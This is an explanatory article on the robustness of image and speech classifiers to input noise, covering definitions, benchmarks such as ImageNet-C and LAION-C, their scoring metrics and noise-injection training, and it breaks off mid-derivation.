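# Making AI Systems Robust to Noisy Inputs: Methods, Measurement and the Shortage of General Techniques

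## What input noise is and what it means to withstand it

Input noise is any unintended change to an input that leaves the correct answer the same. Examples include grain in a dark photograph, traffic behind a voice on the telephone, and two swapped letters in a typed question. The photograph still shows the same face, the caller spoke the same words, and the question has the same answer. AI systems that classify images, transcribe speech or read text can lose much of their accuracy on such inputs, including many that people handle easily. Engineers have built many defences, but most are designed for one known type of noise in one application.

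In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone to detect what is ahead. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses pointed to further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those the system lost track of the vehicle in front or never detected it. Sun glare, one such condition, is input noise because it changes the camera image without changing what is on the road. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the software that detects degraded vision might have affected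 three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a further stage of investigation and not a finding of a defect.

### Where noise enters

Hardware removes some noise before it reaches the model, which has to handle the rest. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common conditions, and it separates out the conditions that a car can clear for itself. Wipers clear ordinary rain, headlights compensate for darkness, and a change of exposure compensates for some of the light that shines into a camera.

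Input noise can come from the sensor, from storage and transmission, or from the environment. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give physical causes for the image noise in their test set, ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and shot noise arises because light comes in discrete units. A camera that moves quickly produces motion blur, and one that is out of focus produces defocus blur. Bit errors scatter wrong pixels over the picture, JPEG compression introduces artefacts, and enlarging a small image makes it blocky. Snow, fog, frost on the lens and changing daylight also affect images, while street noise, wind and other people's chatter affect audio recordings.

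People also add noise when they mistype words, turn away from the microphone or take bad photographs. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, the model could not grade many retinal photographs because staff had taken them in poor lighting.

To study input noise, researchers need to be able to reproduce it. A corruption is one defined type of input noise, such as motion blur or swapped letters, and its severity is the strength at which they apply it. A noise model is a mathematical description of how the noise arises and how it is distributed, and for some corruptions it is short enough to write on one line. Gaussian noise, for example, adds to each pixel an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, which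 alone sets the severity. Fog has no formula that short, so Hendrycks and Dietterich render it with an algorithm that makes a different cloud for every image. How closely such clouds resemble real fog is a separate question.

### Three definitions of robustness

The definitions concern a classifier, a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers on labelled examples to lower the loss, a score for how wrong its predictions are. Engineers often add altered copies of the examples, such as X-rays with the contrast changed, to the training data. This is called data augmentation, and it is the simplest way to prepare a model for a kind of noise they expect.

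Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to input $x$, $y$ for the correct label, and $D$ for the distribution of clean examples. Clean accuracy is the probability that $f(x)=y$. Now take a set $C$ of corruptions, each a function $c$ that turns a clean input into a noisy one. Corruption robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it, is the accuracy averaged over the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

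Ideally the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in practice. Even so, a high average can include very low accuracy on one corruption. A classifier with 90% accuracy on fourteen corruptions and 30% on fog has a corruption robustness of 86% if all fifteen count equally, but it would be unreliable in a car driving through fog.

Perturbation robustness concerns small changes and asks only whether the prediction stays put. For a set $S$ of slight alterations $s$, such as a shift by one pixel, it is

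$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(s(x))=f(x)\big)\right]$$

Perturbation robustness does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that answers "toucan" to every picture has perfect perturbation robustness but is useless. The measure is useful alongside accuracy. In video, for example, a label that flickers from frame to frame undermines trust even if it is usually right.

Adversarial robustness replaces the average over noises with a worst case. It is the probability that the classifier is right about an input and stays right under every change $\delta$ up to a permitted size $r$:

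$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le r\big)$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, express the same idea geometrically, as the probability that the nearest error is further than a given distance from the input. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum over $\delta$ outside the probability, so on a literal reading of their formula the attacker must choose a single change for all inputs. Researchers usually have in mind a stronger attacker, who can fit the change to each input.

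All three definitions start from a clean input, alter it in some stated way and hold the correct answer fixed. Distribution shift is much broader and covers any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and a dry cough or a lost sense of smell was no longer so typical of it. The link between symptoms and disease had changed, but the inputs were not noisy, so cleaning them would not have helped. Noise can also occur without shift. If a camera is equally grainy in training and in use, the two distributions match, but the grain still lowers accuracy because it hides detail.

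### Random noise and worst-case noise

A small calculation shows why the gap between an average and a worst case is larger than intuition suggests. Suppose a linear classifier takes inputs made of 10,000 numbers, computes a weighted sum of those numbers, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. The inputs exactly at the threshold form a flat decision boundary. One input lies at distance 2 from this boundary, and we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its coordinates.

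Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the input across it. This part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$, regardless of how many coordinates the input has. The probability of a flipped answer is therefore $\Phi(-2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 2.3% for $\sigma=1$ and 15.9% for $\sigma=2$.

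The noise is far longer than its component toward or away from the boundary, which is the only part that affects the answer. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ coordinates, so in 10,000 dimensions noise with $\sigma=1$ has a length of about 100, yet it leaves the answer unchanged nearly 98 times in 100. Someone who knows the weights can instead push the input directly toward the boundary. A change just over 2 in length, about a fiftieth of the length of the random noise, then flips the answer every time.

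Ford and colleagues use the same formula in reverse, to calculate a distance from an error rate. If a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input at $\sigma=0.1$, its nearest error is 0.23 away from the original input. If the input has three coordinates, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away, closer than that error. For a small colour image, which has 3,072 coordinates, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error.

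Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version. They compare the shortest distance to an input that gets a different answer with the distance to such an input in a random direction. The ratio of random to shortest distance grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For linear classifiers this holds with high probability, up to constant factors. For a curved boundary it holds if the boundary is flat enough, but the maximum curvature allowed shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, so the condition becomes very strict for large images.

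Fawzi and colleagues tested whether real networks meet this condition mostly in an intermediate case, which they call semi-random noise. They chose a random subspace of $m$ dimensions and searched inside it for the smallest change that causes an error. Theory predicts that this change is $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one in any direction. Across four pairings of an image network with a dataset, the average ratio came within 10% of the prediction, even for subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions. This is good support for the theory in the intermediate case, but it also means that searching a random 1% of the dimensions is enough to find a harmful change only about ten times the minimum length. For a single random direction, they give the theorem and one example, an image of a cauliflower for which the ratio was about 400. Ford and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence.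 For several networks on two image datasets, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and searched for the nearest error. Most test images fell close to the linear prediction.

Ordinary noise can still cause errors in high dimensions if it changes many coordinates together. Thousands of independent small changes usually move an input very little towards the boundary, but changes in weather and lighting are not independent across coordinates. Suppose that a change in the light adds 0.05 to each of the 10,000 coordinates in the example, a change of length 5. Gaussian noise of the same length would practically never move the input 2 units towards the boundary. But if the classifier happens to weight all coordinates equally, the change in the light moves the input either straight towards the boundary and well past it, or straight away from it, even though nobody chose the change to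 do damage. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to correlated Gaussian noise, in which coordinates move together, as well as to sparse noise and to the rounding of values. Fog and motion blur are even further from the independent case because their effect depends on the picture underneath.

### Robust in what respect, and to what

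A buyer or an engineer thus learns almost nothing from the word "robust" on its own. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues summarised around 370 papers and found the notion ill-defined. The general definition they report concerns a model's tolerance of errors in its own parameters and does not cover inputs.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that a claim of robustness has to specify a target (what must stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (which changes count) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). "This speech recogniser is robust" specifies only the recogniser. A complete claim, which a test could show to be false, could be that the recogniser's word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken) rises by at most two percentage points in street noise, as long as the voice is at least ten times as powerful as the noise.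 Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, also include a domain and a tolerance in their definition, as a stated range of input changes and a permitted loss of performance.

Whether a system counts as robust to noise can depend on which aspect of its performance is measured. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter should reject some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. The shop may accept false alarms to miss fewer thefts. Noise that makes both systems flag more cases would lower the shop system's precision but leave the children safe, so a single figure for "accuracy under noise" would misdescribe at least one of them. Tamponi and colleagues also argue that no single definition of the relevant changes can cover every system,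 because they depend on the system and on where it operates.

Requiring a safety margin around every input would avoid the need to list kinds of noise, but *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) shows the problem with a fixed margin. Suppose that whenever a classifier of handwritten digits answers "2", it must give the same answer for every realistic image within some fixed distance. Suppose also that any realistic image can be morphed into any other through a series of realistic images. If we start from a 2 that the classifier labels correctly and move towards a 3 in steps shorter than the margin, the classifier must answer "2" after every step, so it also labels the 3 a "2". Only classifiers that always or never answer "2" meet the requirement. Hornischer's main theorem reaches a similar result from four general principles, without the assumption about morphing. The argument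 doesn't apply to probabilistic margins or margins that vary from input to input, so it doesn't rule out methods that raise average accuracy under noise.

### Best practices and general techniques

Once a team has specified the noise and the tolerance, it can usually do something about the noise. A team that builds a speech recogniser for cars can record road noise, mix it into the training examples and measure the word error rate on the road. This is a best practice, meaning a procedure that has worked for a particular application and its known noise. Much of its value lies in the recordings, which would not help a clinic whose retinal photographs come out too dark.

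A general technique would be a method that improves robustness across applications to noise its designer did not specify. This is a demanding standard, but it requires improvement, not immunity to all noise. The only fair test uses noise that played no part in the design. Ben Braiek and Khomh concede that such tests are difficult because natural changes are often unanticipated, so testers substitute artificial distortions for the ones they cannot foresee.

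Few methods meet this standard, and it is not obvious why. Different kinds of noise may have too little in common for one method to handle them all, in which case engineers should expect to keep developing separate methods for each application. Or they may have enough in common, but current training methods fail to use it. Better training could then replace many of the separate methods.

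## How robustness to noise is measured

Researchers usually measure an image classifier's robustness to noise by corrupting a standard set of test photographs and counting the errors. Most use ImageNet-C or a benchmark modelled on it.

### ImageNet-C step by step

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images:

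- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted copies. At severity 1 the damage can be hard to notice, and at severity 5 it can nearly destroy the picture.

Researchers may train on any other data, but they should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so if they do. They can tune their methods on four extra corruption types supplied for that purpose (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Without this rule, a high score could just mean that the model had been trained on the test corruptions.

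The rule still allows training on corruptions similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit training with uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed interval to each pixel and looks much like Gaussian noise. Training this way follows the rule, but Gaussian noise is then not held out in the strict sense, which requires that a corruption neither appear in training nor resemble anything that does.

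Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. In an example from Ford and colleagues, accuracy under Gaussian noise at severity 5 was 57% on images corrupted in memory and 10% on the stored files. Two groups can therefore test one network on the same nominal corruption and get very different results.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

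Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with a reference. They chose AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the percentage of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

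A network that makes few errors on clean images will usually make fewer on noisy ones too, even if noise costs it just as much. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

In an invented example with a single corruption, networks A and B both have a clean error of 24%, and the reference has a clean error of 43.5%.

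| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 315 |
| Network B | 25 | 30 | 70 | 95 | 95 | 315 |
| Reference | 70 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 410 |

Network A's corruption error is 315/410, or 77%. Its relative corruption error is (315 − 120)/(410 − 217.5), or 101%. So A makes about a quarter fewer errors than the reference on noisy inputs, but noise raises its error rate slightly more than it raises the reference's.

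Network B gets the same two scores, but mild noise barely affects it and strong noise makes it fail almost completely. It is a much better choice for a camera whose noise rarely exceeds severity 2, and neither score shows this. The relative corruption error also gives a perfect zero to a classifier that guesses at random, because noise doesn't lower its accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet with ResNet-50. Clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose from 100% to 105.0%. They concluded that years of better architectures had barely changed robustness itself, and that the gains under corruption came mostly from better overall accuracy.

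Across all 15 corruptions, AlexNet's raw error rate averages about 79% and ResNet-50's about 61%, as calculated from the published AlexNet figures. Corruption raises AlexNet's error rate by 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 37.

But this conclusion holds only for the number of accuracy points lost, not for the share of accuracy kept. Under corruption, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%, which is a clear improvement. A weak classifier also has fewer points to lose, so counting lost points makes it look more robust than it is.

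Readers also have to check which formula a paper uses, because papers now define "mCE" differently. *ODF-Net* (2026) defines it as 100 minus the average accuracy under corruption, with no reference network, and warns that its values are not comparable with normalised ones. ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C would be about 61 by that definition, instead of the normalised 76.7. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) averages over 19 corruptions instead of 15, including speckle noise, spatter and saturation, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning.

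### Flip probability and other tests without labels

ImageNet-P, the companion dataset, measures perturbation robustness, or whether the answer stays put under slight changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of perturbation. In one kind, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different answers:

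$$\mathrm{FP}^f=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\right]$$

Frames with random noise have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate.

ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, gave different predictions for 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames when the picture slowly changed in scale. ResNet-50's mean flip rate was 58.0%, so its predictions were much steadier than AlexNet's, even though its relative mCE was no better.

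The less accurate of two classifiers can even have the better flip probability. If a classifier labels the first 15 frames of a 31-frame sequence correctly and gives the other 16 the same wrong label, its prediction changes once in 30 comparisons between consecutive frames, a flip probability of 3.3%. A classifier that mislabels only one frame in the middle changes its prediction twice, so it has a worse flip probability of 6.7% despite being right on 30 of the 31 frames.

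Counting how often corruption changes a model's answers requires no labeled images, so a hospital or a carmaker can run the test on thousands of its own pictures. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that output an embedding instead of a label. An embedding is a long list of numbers that other programs use to classify the image or estimate depth. The researchers corrupted each image at several strengths and measured how far apart the resulting embeddings were.

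One measure uses the largest angle between any two embeddings of the same image. If $c_{\min}$ is the cosine of that angle, the score is $(1-c_{\min})/2$, so 0 means no change. Another measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, which each have length 1. The two measures can give different results. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle are as scattered as three can be, and the ball has the maximum radius of 1, but the angle score is only 0.75.

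Liu and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine corruptions and found that average classification accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as these scores rose. An engineer could fit that line once on labelled images and then use it to estimate the loss of accuracy on unlabelled ones.

### Noise-level curves and thresholds

Severities from 1 to 5 are arbitrary steps. Speech engineers have a physical scale instead, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the wanted signal with the power of the noise:

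$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\mathrm{signal}}}{P_{\mathrm{noise}}}\ \text{decibels}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 decibels (dB), the voice and the noise are equally powerful. At 10 dB the voice is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at 20 dB it is a hundred times as powerful. To produce a chosen SNR, the tester multiplies a noise recording by $\sqrt{P_{\mathrm{signal}}/(P_{\mathrm{noise}}\cdot 10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10})}$ and adds it to a clean recording of speech. Measuring the word error rate at several SNRs gives a curve of error rate against SNR.

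Averaging error rates across noise levels can hide the fact that one system is better in quiet conditions and another in noisy ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that one speech recogniser has word error rates of 4%, 9% and 60% at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 0 dB, and another has 8%, 12% and 35%. The second has the lower average, 18% against 24%, but would make twice as many errors in a quiet office, at 20 dB. The two error curves cross somewhere between 10 and 0 dB, so a buyer needs to know whether the device will mostly be used above or below that point.

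SNR is a ratio of average powers, so very different noises can produce the same value. A steady hum and a few slammed doors can give a ten-second clip the same SNR, even though the hum faintly covers every word and the slams completely drown out two or three. The SNR also depends on whether the tester includes the speaker's pauses when averaging the power of the voice. To interpret a curve of performance against SNR, readers therefore need a description of the noise and of how the tester computed the ratio.

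A tester can also look for the smallest noise that changes the answer, by starting with a clean input and raising the noise until the classifier fails. With random noise, one draw may cause an error where the next does not, so the threshold has to be the level at which a chosen share of noisy copies fail. For the linear classifier in the previous section, whose input lay at distance 2 from the decision boundary, Gaussian noise causes errors on 1% of copies at $\sigma = 2/2.33$, or about 0.86.

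If a classifier that fails on an input at one noise level also fails on it at every higher level, the accuracy curve can be computed from the thresholds, because the share of inputs with thresholds below a given level is the share that fails at that level. Unlike the curve, the thresholds also let an engineer identify which inputs are fragile. However, real classifiers sometimes fail at a moderate level and recover at a higher one, and a search that jumps between levels can miss the earlier failure. The median threshold is also a poor summary for safety, since half of the inputs fail at lower noise levels.

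### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a classifier has a true failure rate $p$ under some noise. The probability that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. One failure in those 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

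The trials have to be independent, but in practice they often are not. Three thousand video frames from one foggy drive show the same road and fog and much the same traffic, so they may count as only a handful of independent trials. Likewise, the 75 corrupted copies of a photograph in ImageNet-C all show the same object. Scores also vary by chance between training runs, since two networks trained in the same way from different random starting points will not score identically. For this reason, *ODF-Net* repeats its experiments with three random starts and reports the spread.

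Even when trials are independent, the bound applies only to the mixture of noise the tester sampled. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 trials had dense fog. That is 30 trials, and zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. If the system then moves to a valley where a fifth of winter mornings have dense fog, fog alone could cause failures in nearly 2% of cases, about twenty times the original bound. The test gives no bound for conditions the tester never sampled, such as sleet.

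### Later benchmarks

ImageNet-C covers one task, naming the main object in a still photograph. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) used the same 15 corruptions to test detectors, which find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. They dropped the AlexNet reference. Their main score is the average performance across all corruption types and severities, which they divide by performance on clean images to get the share of performance retained.

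The average precision of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, so it kept 50% of its performance. Average precision is a score out of 100 that accounts for missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The same design kept 60% on the simpler images of Pascal VOC, scored by a more lenient version of the metric, and only 33% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects. A robustness figure therefore applies to a model on a particular dataset, and it would be a mistake to assume that this design would keep 60% of its performance in a car.

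Video has faults that photographs do not. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, built tests with 12 corruptions, including lost data packets, bit errors, two forms of video compression and a changed frame rate. A transmission error can spread to later frames, so a tester cannot reproduce it by corrupting each frame separately. TimeSformer, the best model in their main comparison, classified 82.2% of clean clips correctly on one dataset and 71.4% on average under corruption. Its accuracy fell by about one percentage point when the frame rate changed and by 27 points under fog.

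The laser scans that some robots and cars use are clouds of points in space, so they have no pixels to corrupt. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) therefore defines 15 corruptions that act on the points, which must not be displaced in a way that changes what the object is. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of handwritten digits, applies the same requirement when selecting corruptions. Its creators started with 31 and kept 15 after inspecting the images to check that a person would still read the same digit.

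Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, objected that ImageNet-C ignores the depth of a scene. Its motion blur affects near and far objects equally, even though distant objects appear to move less when a camera moves. They estimated the depth of each scene and used it in most of their 20 corruptions, so that fog thickens with distance and a lens can focus on only the foreground. Classifiers also did badly on the ImageNet version of this test, and their ranking changed somewhat, with one training method only matching another that it had beaten on ImageNet-C.

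Kar and colleagues also argue that their 3D corruptions overlap less than the flat ones. They measured how closely a model's errors under one corruption correlated with its errors under another. The average correlation was 0.28 within the 3D set, 0.32 within the flat set and 0.30 between the two. These differences are too small to be strong evidence, so the main argument for the 3D corruptions is that they are more realistic.

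Outdoors, several types of noise usually occur together. A camera at dusk in the rain has grain, blur and drops on the lens. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes a dataset, Continuously Changing Corruptions, that combines corruptions in pairs. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) trains models on clean images and six corruptions, each applied alone, then tests them on 160 combinations of two to six of those corruptions. Order matters because blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise, while adding noise to a blurred one does not, so six corruptions give 30 ordered pairs. Testing every combination from a longer list at every severity would be infeasible.

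Researchers now often run several of these benchmarks in the same study. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-C, the 3D version, the corrupted COCO images and ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C.

### What an average over corruptions conceals

*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with their captions, has an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C. Its accuracy is 55.0% under changed brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. In the same comparison, TDA, a method that adjusts CLIP while it is in use, raises accuracy on pixelated images from 33.0% to 38.8% and lowers it under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%. These changes barely show in its average of 25.8%. TDA might therefore be useful with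 a low-resolution camera, but it is a poor choice for a grainy night camera.

The average also depends on which corruptions are included. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that there is no objective criterion for choosing them, and that overlapping corruptions give one kind of robustness too much weight. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise all introduce random pixel errors, and CLIP's accuracy on them is nearly identical (13.0%, 14.4% and 13.7%). A method that suppresses pixel noise can therefore improve results on three of the 15 corruptions through a single ability. Yi and colleagues reduced the share of noise and blur in their video test to bring it closer to natural conditions, while Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance their corruption types.

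Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives more weight to progress on the corruptions that AlexNet handles best. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images with changed brightness, its lowest error rate for any corruption, and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. If a new network classifies ten more images in every hundred correctly, its corruption error falls by 18 points for brightness but by only 11 for impulse noise.

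*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) scores each model by its lowest result under any corruption at a given severity, instead of its average. It covers 61 detectors and 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture. The lowest score reveals a failure in fog that good results in daylight could obscure in an average. However, it depends on a single corruption, so one with an unreasonably harsh setting would make all the models look alike. The overall findings were the same with averages, which suggests that the choice of measure matters less for broad trends than for picking a particular model. The full list of results for the conditions in which the system will work is more useful to a buyer.

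### Severities that match a real sensor

Severity levels are not comparable across types of corruption. *SwordBench* (2026) shows CLIP's accuracy falling noticeably from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise. Researchers also disagree on which levels to use. *SwordBench* omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, following earlier work on models that adapt during use. Scores from the two approaches are hardly comparable, even when both are labelled ImageNet-C.

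Kar and colleagues set their severity levels by image similarity, measured with a standard index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. When a 3D corruption had a 2D counterpart in the older benchmark, they adjusted its strength until the corrupted images were, on average, as similar to the originals as they were in that benchmark. This makes the two benchmarks comparable, but it doesn't measure how often a camera will produce such images.

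Physical units can. For fog, Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where $R$ is the clear image, $A$ the light scattered by the air, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. Each pixel is a mixture of the object and the grey of the fog, and the share of the object shrinks with distance. Michaelis and colleagues tested detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, a dataset with synthetic fog at $\beta$ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At 0.02, a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast, and contrast drops to 5% at about 150 metres. At 0.005 that happens at about 600 metres. An engineer can compare these distances with visibility records from a weather station and choose the levels that the road actually has.

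The same approach works for camera grain. The variance of shot noise grows in proportion to brightness, and the electronics add a roughly constant amount. Kar and colleagues use this combination for their low-light corruption. To measure it on a particular camera, an engineer photographs a still scene many times, computes each pixel's variance and plots it against the pixel's mean. The slope of the line gives the shot noise, and the intercept gives the electronics' contribution. Repeating this at the sensitivity settings the camera uses by day and by night gives severity levels that correspond to known conditions, such as the median night and the worst night in a hundred. This method does not cover a cracked lens or a failing sensor, which need separate tests.

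### Current scores, and corruptions that are no longer new

The best recent score on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, appears to be 19.6, reported in *DINOv3* (2025). DINOv3 is an image model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on unlabeled images. To test it, its developers left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1, and two models trained on images paired with text, PEcore and SigLIP 2, scored 22.7 and 30.0. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%), so clean accuracy does not explain the ranking on ImageNet-C.

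It is unclear from the results table whether the scores are relative to AlexNet. If they are, DINOv3 misclassifies roughly 15% of corrupted images, about four percentage points more than for clean ones. If they are plain error rates, the difference is eight points. Either way, corruption raises DINOv3's error rate by far less than the 37 points it added to ResNet-50's.

It is less clear how much of that is robustness to unforeseen noise. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C can no longer be used to measure this for models trained on web images. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of such images, and easily found blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed ones. A model trained on that collection has therefore already seen the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, even if its developers never applied any deliberately.

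LAION-C tests models on six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third changes the brightness in a chequerboard pattern. The difficulty ranges from almost none to the point where either people or a standard model can only guess. The test has 16 broad classes and over 130,000 images, enough to make a difference of three percentage points between models statistically significant. Models' scores vary far more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, where they cluster near the top. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 people who took the test in a laboratory.

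Li and colleagues take the lower scores as one sign that the distortions are new to the models. This is weak evidence, because a picture can also be hard to recognise when little of it is left. Image statistics provide better evidence. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from the web pictures and ImageNet-C is about 40. But the new distortions are so artificial that no camera will ever produce them. A good result on LAION-C is evidence that a model can cope with something unfamiliar, but it doesn't show how well the model would do in sleet. Realistic noise is hard to keep out of web-scale training data, so a test for these models has to be less realistic to ensure that its distortions are new to them.

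## Training on noisy inputs

Noise injection is data augmentation that adds random noise to training examples. Most of the experiments below use ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. ImageNet-C is a fairer test of such a network than of models trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

### The algorithm

Networks train on small batches of examples. With noise injection, each training step runs as follows:

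1. Draw Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ for every input in the batch.
2. Add the noise to the inputs, and clip any pixel that leaves the permitted range, usually 0 to 1.
3. Compute the loss on the noisy inputs, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The noise has to be new each time the network trains on an example. If the noisy copy were always the same, the network could memorise it, just as it can memorise the clean original. Fresh noise spreads each example over a small region, which makes it hard for the network to fit any single point exactly.

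### Why it works

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved that weak noise has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. Take a model with one numerical output $f(x)$, a target $t$ and the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-t)^2$. The noise $\xi$ has independent coordinates with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If it is small, the output for the noisy input is approximately

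$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}H\xi$$

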